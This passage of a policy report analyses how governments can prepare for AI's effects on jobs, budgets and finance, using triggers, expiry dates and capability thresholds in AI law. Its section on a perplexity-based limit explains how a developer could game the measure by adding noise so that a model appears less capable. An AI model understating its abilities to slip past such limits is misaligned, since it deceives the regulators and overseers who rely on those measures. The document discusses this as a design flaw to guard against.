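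| Unemployment insurance | 62.3% | 55.8% | 63.2% | 64.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Universal basic income | 37.4% | 34.6% | 39.5% | 47.9% | 0 | −2 |
| Job guarantee | 13.7% | 34.6% | 28.9% | 57.1% | 0 | +1 to +2 |

The public likes both narrow and broad measures, while economists mostly prefer the narrow ones. The economists' preferences aren't explained by the effects they predicted. They liked the job guarantee least, even though they expected it to bring the most people into the workforce. Most supported better unemployment insurance although they expected it to do nothing for growth, and some valued it as a way to stabilise society.

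Economists were almost evenly split on basic income, with 38.2 percent opposed and some unsure. The survey question on whether the government should adopt each policy did not specify how fast AI would progress. Someone who opposes a basic income today might support it after mass layoffs. Some respondents wrote that rapid progress would make a basic income inevitable.

### Measures worth having anyway

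Collecting statistics on AI use and jobs costs little, but governments have to start before they need the data. The US Census Bureau broadened its question about AI only in late 2025, so there are no answers to the new question for 2024. Danish researchers could link AI use to pay and hiring because Denmark keeps detailed employment records.

The cost of unemployment insurance rises and falls with the number of people who lose their jobs, so if AI destroys few jobs, few people claim. The same benefits would also help the electricians and engineers building data centres if the AI boom collapsed. Under the survey's proposal, someone who earned $60,000 a year would receive benefits at a rate of $45,000 a year, and American benefits would last 78 weeks instead of the usual 26.

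That proposal covers only people displaced by automation, and American experience with trade suggests that this restriction is a mistake. In 1962 Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which offered income support and training to workers who lost their jobs because of imports. Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, recounts that officials approved none of the first 26 applications, partly because the law required such strict proof that imports had caused the job losses. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, cut the benefits in 1981, expanded the programme in 2009 and let it lapse in 2022.

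Even when TAA was working, it did not reach most of the people it was meant for. The United States lost as many as 2 million jobs to competition from China in the early and mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006 the programme covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year began training.

A laid-off accountant would find it even harder to prove that AI was the cause, because the firm may have bought new software and lost a client in the same month. Leibenluft therefore favours better support for everyone who loses a job, with some extra help for people whom AI affects unusually badly. This would also avoid giving a well-paid analyst replaced by AI more help than a cleaner whose employer went bankrupt.

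### Does retraining work?

The official evaluation of TAA, summarised in *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet, 2012), compared participants with similar unemployed workers outside the programme. In the fourth year after losing their jobs, participants earned between $3,300 less than the comparison workers and about the same. After counting the cost of services and the earnings participants gave up while training, the estimated net loss to society was $53,802 per participant.

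However, participants finished their courses during the recession that began in 2007, while many people in the comparison group had gone back to work before it. Four years is also a short time to judge training that can last more than two years.

Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, followed about 300,000 workers for up to ten years. Some of the government investigators who ruled on Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) applications were much more lenient than others, and which one handled a case was largely luck. Hyman could therefore compare similar workers whose chances of getting help differed only because of the investigator they got. Workers who received help gave up about $10,000 in earnings while training but were about $50,000 ahead after ten years.

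Training and income support together cost about $25,000 a year, so two years cost roughly what the worker gained. Hyman estimates an annual return of 0 to 9.1 percent and considers this a lower bound. By the tenth year, participants no longer earned more than other workers, perhaps because their new skills were outdated. The gains faded only in states where training was short. Hyman's study is better evidence than the official evaluation, but it supports long courses more than retraining in general.

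The main American programme today, under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, mostly helps people look for work. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, analysed 23 million of the programme's records. Only about 5 percent of participants received any training, and 45 percent returned to their previous industry. The results are probably too favourable, because the analysis leaves out people who were still unemployed afterwards.

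Apprenticeships had the best results, but they made up 2 percent of the programme's training in 2023–24. Employers choose their apprentices, so some of the success may come from picking people who would have done well anyway.

Larger gains appear among people who did receive training. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compared trainees with similar people who got only help with their job search. Among workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, training raised earnings by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 a quarter by 2022–2024, mainly because trainees moved into less exposed work. The programme's training vouchers cost about $2,500 each, so a gain of $3,000 a quarter would repay one within three months. A return that high is suspicious, because trainees may have been more determined than the comparison group, and determination is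 much harder to match than age or occupation.

The policy economists favoured most also differs greatly from the existing programme. Its limit of $50,000 per person is 20 times the cost of an average voucher. If it added 0.1 percentage points to growth for five years, GDP would end up about 0.5 percent larger, or roughly $170 billion a year. Even if each trainee earned an extra $12,000 a year, it would take about 14 million trainees to add that much. Respondents may have entered 0.1 because it was the smallest positive number that came to mind.

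The evidence supports expanding apprenticeships and longer courses, and testing them along the way. Where applicants outnumber places, a lottery would be a fair way to choose among them, and comparing winners with losers would show whether the training works.

### Insurance with a limited premium

When someone loses a job and takes a lower-paid one, wage insurance pays part of the difference. Under TAA, workers aged 50 or over could receive half the difference for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000 in total. Someone whose annual pay fell from $60,000 to $48,000 would get $6,000 in the first year and $4,000 in the second.

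Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024) presents a study that compared workers who lost their jobs shortly before and shortly after turning 50. Those eligible for wage insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job in the first two years. Over four years they earned over $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy. The government recovered the whole cost through higher tax revenue and lower unemployment payments.

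The younger workers could still get TAA's training, so some were out of work because they were taking courses. The employment gap disappeared after four years. Similarly, *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) found in Virginia data that wage insurance and training may have similar long-run effects. Wage insurance has the advantage of getting people back to work sooner, without requiring a course.

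A national programme might work less well, because employers who know that many applicants will receive a subsidy may offer lower wages and so keep part of the money. Wage insurance also helps only if displaced workers can find new jobs. In the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, wages outside cognitive occupations are 34 percent higher in 2030 than they would be without AI, so a displaced analyst could move into a job there. If robots could do those jobs too, wage insurance would be little help.

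A government can also prepare for emergency payments without making them. In 2020 Congress added a flat $600 a week to unemployment benefits, partly because many states' old computer systems couldn't calculate a percentage of each person's previous wage. As a result, many people received more than they had earned at work. Better software, current bank details and a draft law would cost very little compared with the payments, and a government could use them in the next pandemic even if AI never created a need for them.

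Taxes are harder to prepare because governments rely heavily on taxing wages. In the extreme scenario, total wages hardly change, so a payroll tax would raise about as much as without AI, while three times as many people would need unemployment benefits. In the combination of moderate AI abilities, severe job disruption and scarce capital described earlier, workers lose income equal to 4.3 percent of GDP. If taxes take 30 percent of wages, the government would lose revenue equal to about 1.3 percent of GDP, or more than $400 billion a year in today's economy.

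Taxing AI's electricity would fall far short of replacing that money. Another proposal in the survey was a tax of $50 per megawatt-hour on heavy AI users. The median economist expects AI to use 7.4 percent of American electricity in 2030 if progress is rapid. That is about 300 million megawatt-hours, so the tax would raise at most $15 billion that year.

Taxes on profits, capital gains or consumption could raise far more. But investors can move capital abroad, so a country may need agreements with others before it taxes capital heavily, and these take years to negotiate. Governments could start the talks and draft the laws now at little cost, but raising the taxes now would discourage investment even if wages never fell.

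### Bets on a large change

The survey's basic income would pay $12,000 a year to roughly 270 million adults, a total of about $3.2 trillion, or almost 10 percent of GDP. The 15 percent value-added tax that would fund it could raise that much only if it covered nearly everything households buy. The median economist expected the policy to lower workforce participation by two percentage points, or more than 5 million people. That would be a serious loss if employers still needed them, but a much smaller one if AI had made jobs scarce.

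Even very high unemployment doesn't make a basic income the best answer. In the extreme scenario, about 20 million people are unemployed. Paying each of them $45,000 a year would cost $900 billion, less than a third of the cost of the basic income, and each would receive almost four times as much.

A basic income becomes the better policy if a large part of the population can never find work again, because benefits that end after 18 months would run out while people still needed them. People also support a basic income as a way to reduce poverty. That argument doesn't depend on a forecast about AI, and a government should judge it separately.

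The job guarantee has the opposite weakness, since its funding is too small for the emergency that might justify it. A 0.5 percent value-added tax would raise about $115 billion a year if it covered all household spending. That would pay for fewer than 4 million full-time jobs at $15 an hour, before counting benefits, supervisors and equipment.

The government could also build AI itself. The survey's "Manhattan Project for AI" would spend 0.4 percent of GDP a year, or about $120 billion, on research and infrastructure. Economists expected it to raise growth by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, the most of any policy. Even so, Karger and colleagues describe the economists' support for it as "middling".

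This may be less of a bargain than it looks. An extra 0.2 points of growth a year would make GDP 1 percent larger after five years, but GDP includes the project's own spending, whether or not anybody uses what it builds. American companies already spend seven times as much on data centres. If a shortage of chips or electricity is holding them back, much of the public money would only raise prices.

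The European Union is betting less. In November 2026, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said Europe planned seven AI "gigafactories" (large computing centres) for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness*. That is around 4 percent of what American companies spend in a year, so it won't put Europe level with them.

The better argument for the gigafactories is that they would protect European researchers and public services if American companies or officials cut off access. This argument doesn't depend on explosive growth, but it would justify only enough computing for essential uses. The EU could also limit its losses by securing land and grid connections first and buying the chips in batches, because a grid connection stays useful for decades and a chip can be outdated within a few years.

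### Growth claims in public budgets

Optimistic forecasts can also help a government defend decisions it has already made. In January 2026 President Trump's Council of Economic Advisers published *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, which lists estimates of AI's effect on GDP from about 1 percent to more than 45 percent. The council wrote that AI investment had raised GDP at an annual rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025, "seemingly ruling out the lowest few estimates".

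Acemoglu's low estimate, however, covers firms' gains from using AI, not their spending to build it. The council's figure is also an annual rate that lasted half a year, so it amounts to about 0.65 percent of GDP. Furman's later estimate for the building boom, which accounts for imported equipment, is about 0.3 percent.

The council repeated its argument that spring in the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, which also promotes a July 2025 law that lets companies deduct the full price of data-centre equipment from their taxable profits at once. A company that buys servers for $10 million and pays tax at 21 percent saves $2.1 million in the first year, instead of $420,000 a year for five years. If the company stays profitable, the government gets most of the difference back later, and at an interest rate of 4 percent the delay costs the government about $155,000. If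 the company fails, the government may never recover the money.

The council's growth estimates could do more damage if a government budgeted for them. The council predicts that deregulation, in AI and elsewhere, will make the economy 6 to 17 percent larger by 2045. The federal government collects about 17 percent of GDP in tax. If it budgeted for the top of that range and growth came in at the bottom, its revenue would fall short by nearly 2 percent of today's GDP every year.

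Britain's 2025 Spending Review drew on a government estimate that digital technology and AI could save the public sector up to £45 billion a year, according to Global Government Forum's *Measuring up*. WireByte's *UK Gov Digital Savings Hype Criticized by MPs* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee called such claims "minister-led hype".

A trial in late 2024 gives some idea of how ambitious the figure is. The government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, and they estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day, or about 6 percent of a working day. The National Audit Office's *Effective government workforce planning is key* puts the public sector's staff costs at £260 billion. So if all 6.2 million public employees, including nurses and firefighters, saved as much time, and the government cut staff costs by the same proportion, it would save about £15 billion.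 The other £30 billion would have to come from elsewhere, such as moving services online, or from much better AI.

Even the £15 billion is too high, because saving staff time doesn't automatically save money. If each person in a team of ten saves 6 percent of their time, the team gains a little over half a job's worth of time, but the employer still pays ten salaries. When the Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own Copilot pilot, it found no firm evidence that the time saved had raised productivity. The National Audit Office has since warned public bodies not to assume that such gains will produce savings across an organisation, according to Digital Watch's *UK NAO guide sets AI oversight questions for public bodies*. Markson (2026) reports in *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, has also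 called for stronger evidence.

The £45 billion is a defensible estimate of what might be saved, but presenting it as money the government will have is hype. If a treasury cuts a department's budget in advance and the savings don't appear, services will get worse. It would be safer to let the department try the technology first and cut its budget only after its costs have fallen.

### If the investment boom ends

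Governments are exposed to AI forecasts even if they spend nothing on AI. In its December 2025 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England noted that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years. It expected about half to come from outside the companies, mostly as debt. That makes a fall in AI share prices more dangerous, because lenders could lose money as well as shareholders.

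Suppose a developer builds a data centre for $10 billion, of which $8 billion is borrowed. If its main tenant fails and the building is worth only $5 billion, the developer loses its $2 billion and the lenders lose $3 billion. Many lenders to such projects are investment funds rather than banks, but some of those funds have borrowed from banks. Regulators can ask banks now how much they would lose if several such projects failed at once. This costs little and doesn't require predicting a crash.

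A crash could happen even if AI proves transformative. Railways and the internet both changed the economy, but investors lost fortunes on companies that built too much too early. By Furman's estimates, around 500,000 Americans would be put out of work if the building boom ended and share prices stopped rising. A credit crisis would make the damage worse.

Tax revenue can fall much faster than GDP. After the internet bubble burst, US capital gains tax revenue fell from $127 billion in 2000 to $49 billion in 2002, according to the Treasury. A government that had used the boom's revenue to pay for permanent programmes would have had to borrow, raise taxes or cut spending just as more people were claiming unemployment benefits. A finance ministry can reduce this risk by treating unusually high capital gains revenue as temporary and using it to repay debt or build a reserve.

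## Writing triggers, reporting duties and expiry dates into policy

Staged preparation works only if a government moves to the next stage in time. Officials who wait for everyone to agree that it is time to act may wait through most of the emergency. They can settle the question beforehand by writing a trigger into policy, so that an agreed response starts without a new vote once a published figure crosses a set threshold.

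### A trigger for job losses

Writing a trigger requires five decisions. The table gives an example of each for a scheme that lengthens unemployment benefits when office jobs start to disappear.

| Decision | Worked example |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Unemployment among people whose last job was in an occupation exposed to AI, compared with its low over the past year |
| Threshold | A rise of 0.3 percentage points starts preparations, and 0.5 points starts payments |
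| Response, and who carries it out | State unemployment offices pay benefits for 52 weeks instead of 26 to anyone who loses a job. The labour secretary announces the change within a week and has no power to refuse |
| Allowance for delay | States install the software and draft the forms now |
| End | The extra weeks stop once the rate has stayed near its old level for six months. The law lapses after five years unless the legislature renews it |

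The scheme covers everyone out of work because few people can prove why they lost a job, as the history of Trade Adjustment Assistance shows.

The indicator adapts the Sahm rule, which the economist Claudia Sahm devised to detect recessions. As Michaillat and Saez (2024), in *Has the Recession Started?*, set it out, the first step is to average the unemployment rate *u* over three months, which smooths out chance movements:

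*ū*(*t*) = [*u*(*t*) + *u*(*t* − 1) + *u*(*t* − 2)] / 3

The indicator is the three-month average unemployment rate among exposed workers minus the lowest value of that average over the past 12 months. For example, if the rate was 3.2, 3.5 and 3.8 percent in the last three months, the average is 3.5 percent. If the lowest average was 2.9 percent, the indicator is 0.6 points, which is enough to start payments.

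Sahm's threshold for the whole labour force is 0.5 points. From 1960 to 2022 it signalled all nine American recessions, on average 2.1 months after they began, with no false alarms. A lower threshold gives an earlier warning but more false alarms. Wikipedia's *Sahm rule* counts five or six false alarms at 0.3 points, two at 0.4 and one at 0.5.

The scenarios by Korinek and colleagues give a rough idea of how useful the earlier warning is. In the extreme scenario, unemployment among cognitive workers is 17.9 percent in January 2030, 15 points above normal. In the substantial scenario, it is 1.6 points above normal. The dates below assume, for illustration, that the excess over normal unemployment doubles every four months until January 2030.

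| Threshold | False alarms in past US data | Crossed in the extreme scenario | Crossed in the substantial scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | Five or six | May 2028 | June 2029 |
| 0.4 points | Two | June 2028 | July 2029 |
| 0.5 points | One | August 2028 | September 2029 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 therefore brings the trigger forward by three months but adds four or five false alarms. That may be worthwhile for extending unemployment benefits. If a false alarm led 300,000 people to claim 13 extra weeks at $500 a week, it would cost about $2 billion, and the money would go to people who were out of work. A new tax on automation would need a higher threshold, because firms can't easily restart investments they have cancelled.

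A government can also use two thresholds, as the worked example does. Michaillat and Saez combine unemployment with job vacancies and treat a reading of 0.3 points as a possible recession and 0.8 as a certain one, with the probability rising in a straight line between them. The reading for August 2024 was 0.54, so they put the chance that a recession had started at (0.54 − 0.3)/(0.8 − 0.3), or 48 percent. There was no recession, but a government that had responded by checking its software would have lost very little.

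A threshold that worked in the past may not keep working. Michaillat (2025), in *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests*, built 95,832 indicators from unemployment and vacancies, and 1,028 of them identified every American recession since 1929 without error. But when he simulated choosing an indicator using only the data available at the time, the one selected from 1995 onwards falsely signalled a recession during the slowdown of 2023–2024. Choosing indicators for the earliest first warnings gave the worst results on later episodes. A threshold that works in one country may also fail in another. *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026) finds that Sahm's 0.5-point threshold detects only 4 of Japan's 11 recessions. There are no past episodes of AI job losses on which to test a trigger, so its first threshold will be partly a guess and should come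 with a date for revising it.

The law also has to define "exposed". California already publishes monthly figures on new unemployment claims from highly exposed occupations. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) counts these claims in two ways. In September 2026, the three-month average was 49,900 if "exposed" meant occupations whose tasks AI could do, and 65,300 if it meant occupations where people were observed using AI. The first average had fallen by 4.4 percent and the second by 9.1 percent.

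Hyman and colleagues found no statewide surge in claims up to May 2026, but claims from exposed workers had risen in the San Francisco Bay Area and among graduates. A statewide trigger would miss increases like these. But watching many groups separately makes false alarms more likely. If each of 20 groups had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be 64 percent (1 − 0.95^20).

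Comparing unemployment with its recent low also fails when unemployment stays high. If the rate rises from 3 to 6 percent and stays there, the recent low is also 6 percent a year later, and the indicator falls to zero while twice as many people are out of work as before. The level of unemployment, not the rise, should therefore determine when the scheme ends. The existing American programme, Extended Benefits, has had a similar problem. It adds up to 13 or 20 weeks of benefits, depending partly on economic conditions in each state, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance*. Its triggers generally compare a state's unemployment with the rate in the previous two years. After the 2008 financial crisis, unemployment stayed high for so long that states were about to lose the extra weeks, so in 2010 Congress let them add a third year to the comparison.

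An unemployment trigger also misses harm from lower pay. If cognitive workers' wages adjust immediately in the extreme scenario, their pay collapses but the payments would never start. A second trigger based on wages in exposed occupations would catch this, although longer unemployment benefits would be the wrong response.

### Counting back from 2030

Suppose a new support programme takes 18 months to set up. To have it running by January 2030, when unemployment in the extreme scenario reaches 11.9 percent overall, a government must start by July 2028. On the illustrative path, the indicator crosses 0.5 points in August 2028 and statisticians publish the figure in early September. A government that waited for that figure would open the programme in March 2030.

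Even January 2030 is a poor target for having the programme ready, because people would be losing their jobs throughout 2029. In January 2029, cognitive workers' unemployment rate would already be almost two percentage points above normal. To be ready by then, a government would have to start the 18 months of preparation in July 2027, when the excess would be less than a tenth of a point, too small for any survey to detect. A jobs trigger would come too late to start that work, so the government should do it in advance and use the trigger only to release the money.

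Current American proposals use the national unemployment rate, which reacts later than the trigger for exposed occupations. In October 2026 Senate Democrats introduced a bill under which unemployment benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reaches 8.5 percent (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). The party lacked a Senate majority at the time, and Blake thought the bill might face long odds. Anthropic's (2026) economic policy framework proposes one set of measures for unemployment of about 5 percent and a stronger set for about 10 percent, including longer benefits and government rules to slow worker displacement. On the illustrative path, unemployment passes 8.5 percent in October 2029 and 10 percent in December 2029, more than a year after the trigger for exposed occupations. In the substantial scenario, it reaches neither level.

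The national unemployment rate is widely understood, and its larger sample makes it less noisy than a figure for one group. Anthropic also advises watching wages, underemployment and labour's share of income, and notes that the triggers for Extended Benefits can activate late and unevenly. A bill could keep the 8.5 percent trigger, add one for exposed occupations, and start payments when either is met.

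### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is the equivalent of a jobs trigger for dangerous AI capabilities. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, then its developer must have certain protections in place. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, gives the example of a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to make sure users could not easily get that help.

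The idea spread through company policies. In September 2023 the testing organisation now called METR described "responsible scaling policies", and Anthropic published the first one. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for unacceptable risk. Under this approach, people who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. Someone who thinks AI will never help a novice build a weapon should expect a commitment triggered by that ability to impose almost no burden.

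One such commitment took effect in May 2025, when Anthropic released its new model, Claude Opus 4, with tighter security and stronger filters. It did so because it could not rule out that the model would give meaningful help to people with basic technical training who wanted to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment, made in 2023, to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors pressed ahead. The argument has some merit, since a pause by one company may only give the lead to a less careful one. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, so it could have foreseen this pressure when it made the commitment. Since 2025, OpenAI's policy has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival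 releases a dangerous system without similar protections.

### What the laws require

Governments have begun to write their own rules for the most capable models.

| Rule | What brings it into play | What follows | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In effect since January 2026 |
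| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, after amendments | Publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Training with more than 10²⁵ calculations | Assess and reduce large-scale risks, and report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Use in areas such as hiring and credit | Risk management, record-keeping and human oversight | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
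| US voluntary framework | No published threshold | Government access to top models up to 30 days before release | Created by executive order in June 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, or any of a list of "precursor" traits | A ban | Introduced in September 2026, not law |

SB 53 largely lets companies decide which risks trigger action and what that action will be. A large developer must publish how it identifies catastrophic risks and what it will do about them, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for breaking the company's own rules. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but the company can still weaken the promise if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine is also tiny for the leading companies, equal to about ten minutes of revenue for one that takes in $50 billion a year.

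The reporting duties are probably more valuable than the fines. Under SB 53, large developers also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, which outsiders would otherwise know nothing about. Casper and colleagues favour rules like these, which produce evidence with little burden. The duties' future is uncertain because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

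#### Computing thresholds grow old

Laws set thresholds by the computing used in training because developers know that figure before training ends, while tests of ability come later. But computing is only a proxy for ability, and the relation between the two changes. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations. Developers also learn to get the same ability from less computing. If the amount they need falls by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ calculations today will take 10²⁵ in about two years (log 10 / log 3 = 2.1). A fixed threshold can therefore cover too many harmless models and miss a small, dangerous one.

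Both laws allow for this. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new act of parliament, and a company can argue that its model is safe despite exceeding it. In California, a state department must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions. SB 53 also counts the computing a developer uses to improve a model after its initial training, a stage that has become a much larger part of the work.

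The EU's high-risk rules had the opposite problem. Their start date arrived before anyone had finished the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow. In November 2025 the Commission proposed starting the rules a set time after it had confirmed that standards and other support were available, with final deadlines in case that never happened. Member states and the European Parliament preferred fixed dates. Fixed dates let companies plan, and they stop the Commission from delaying the rules by withholding its confirmation. But if the standards are late again, the EU will have to either postpone the rules again or enforce them when companies don't know how to follow them.

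#### A response without a trigger

The American framework of June 2026 is voluntary, and the order that created it disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. This action and the limits on GPT-5.6's first release amount to licensing in practice, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The Information reported that the administration was still refusing in November to release information about the framework.

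Officials can respond faster this way than through legislation, and they can react to a danger nobody had thought to list. But a company that doesn't know what triggered the order can't design its next model to avoid one, and the public can't tell whether the reason was a real danger or a political quarrel. The government could act just as quickly and still publish which model capabilities concern it, let an order lapse after 30 days unless officials renew it with written reasons, and state what a company must show to have it lifted.

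#### A threshold that may lie behind us

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw superintelligent systems and any system with a listed precursor trait. Reason magazine objected in a headline that the bill would criminalise today's AI. If existing models already have one of the traits, the clause would immediately ban them rather than act as a trigger.

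The bill's supporters could reply that the threshold has to be set well before AI becomes dangerous, because nobody could enforce a ban against a superintelligence that already exists. They have also called openly for a pause in advanced development. But a legislator who votes for the bill as a precaution against future systems should first ask which current systems it covers. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. That ban would also pose a measurement problem, because AI already writes most of the leading companies' code and legislators would have to specify how much help is too much.

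### Can a text-prediction score limit AI?

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, to set the limits. A joint limit would answer the objection that led Anthropic to abandon its own promise, because no company would have to stop alone.

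To calculate perplexity, a tester shows the model a text and records the probability *p* that it gave each word before seeing it. Over *N* words,

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_N)^(−1/*N*)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and one that gives each a quarter has a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit would forbid companies to go below a certain figure without stronger safeguards. The measure takes little compute, works on any fresh text and has no maximum score for models to reach after a year. Scores also improve smoothly as developers train larger models on more data. Kaplan led the 2020 paper that made this pattern famous.

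On 4 December Kaplan responded for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success.

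A developer could game a limit based on perplexity by blending random noise into its model's predictions. Suppose the model has a perplexity of 2, and the noise lowers the probability it gives each correct word from 50 percent to 40. Its perplexity rises to 2.5, which makes it look weaker. But if the model writes by choosing the most likely word, and the noise is spread thinly over thousands of alternatives, its output will stay the same. Companies usually want high test scores, and testers have learned to look for cheating that raises them, but a limit would give companies a reason to make their models look less able than they are.

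The objection about reinforcement learning is harder to answer. This training can teach a model to use software, check its work and stay on a task for days without making it any better at predicting an ordinary page of text, so two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in what they can do. The rule would also make perplexity less informative, because companies close to the limit would put their effort into training that the limit doesn't count.

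Kaplan works for a competitor that the limit would also bind, but his objections concern how the measure works, and other researchers can test them. The objections don't rule out a joint limit. The companies could add tests of long tasks, hacking and AI research, and have outsiders run them on the version of the model that employees use.

They would then have to decide how to combine the measures. Michaillat and Saez require both unemployment and vacancies to signal a recession, which removes false alarms. This works because nobody is trying to hold either figure down. If an AI limit required every measure to cross its threshold, a company could avoid it by suppressing just one. It is safer to start a review when any single measure crosses its threshold, even though this produces more false alarms.

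### Figures that only companies have

Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid progress, and they think AI companies are best placed to track it. They expect companies to be reluctant to share their figures, because rivals could learn from them and regulators could act on them. They also warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative abilities arrive in the late 2020s. A law could require companies to report these figures quarterly, in a standard format, and have an outside auditor check them.

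Data on jobs have similar gaps. The *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report* (2026) by SCSP, an American technology policy group, concludes that the data needed to track AI's effects on work in real time do not yet exist at the necessary scale or quality. Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026) reports that three states now require employers to disclose AI's role in layoffs. It also reports that American employers had cited AI for 142,393 job cuts by the end of November, 21 percent of the year's total and up from 54,694 a year earlier.

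Those figures record the reasons employers give, and an employer may blame AI for cuts caused by weak sales, since automation sounds better to investors. A new tax on AI layoffs would give the same employer a reason to blame weak sales instead. The disclosures are useful background, but a trigger should be based on payroll and unemployment records, which firms can't change by choosing a different explanation.

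### When the response hurts

A government can also override its own trigger. In 1997 Congress adopted a formula that automatically cut Medicare's payments to doctors whenever spending grew too fast. Starting in 2003, Congress blocked the cuts 17 times, and it abolished the formula in 2015. The indicator worked, but each cut would have hurt doctors and alarmed their patients, and Congress could waive it with a single vote.

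A response is more likely to survive if the people who pay for it can afford it. Requiring an extra test before release is easier to sustain than halting a company's main product for a year. The law can also require a minister who waives a response to publish the reading that triggered it, the reasons for not acting and a date for deciding again. An agency with its own staff and budget will find it easier to act than a minister who has just promised an investment boom.

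### Expiry dates

An expiry date forces a legislature to look again at a rule it wrote with little evidence. It is most useful for restrictions, which tend to gain defenders over time. But a rule can also expire through neglect. An American law protecting companies that shared information about cyberattacks lapsed on 30 September 2025 during a budget dispute, although it had support in both parties. Congress took six weeks to revive it.

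The right default when the legislature does nothing therefore depends on the rule. An emergency order against a single model should lapse within weeks unless officials justify it again. A duty to report incidents should continue until the legislature repeals it, because a gap in the record can't be filled later. Payments to unemployed people should continue until unemployment falls, even if the law authorizing them reaches its expiry date during a crisis.

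For other rules, the review should come about a year before the expiry date and answer questions set in the original law. For a computing threshold, the reviewers could count how many models it covered, how many of those had dangerous abilities, and how many dangerous models it missed. If it covered 60 models, two of them dangerous, and missed three other dangerous ones, the legislature would have good reason to replace it.
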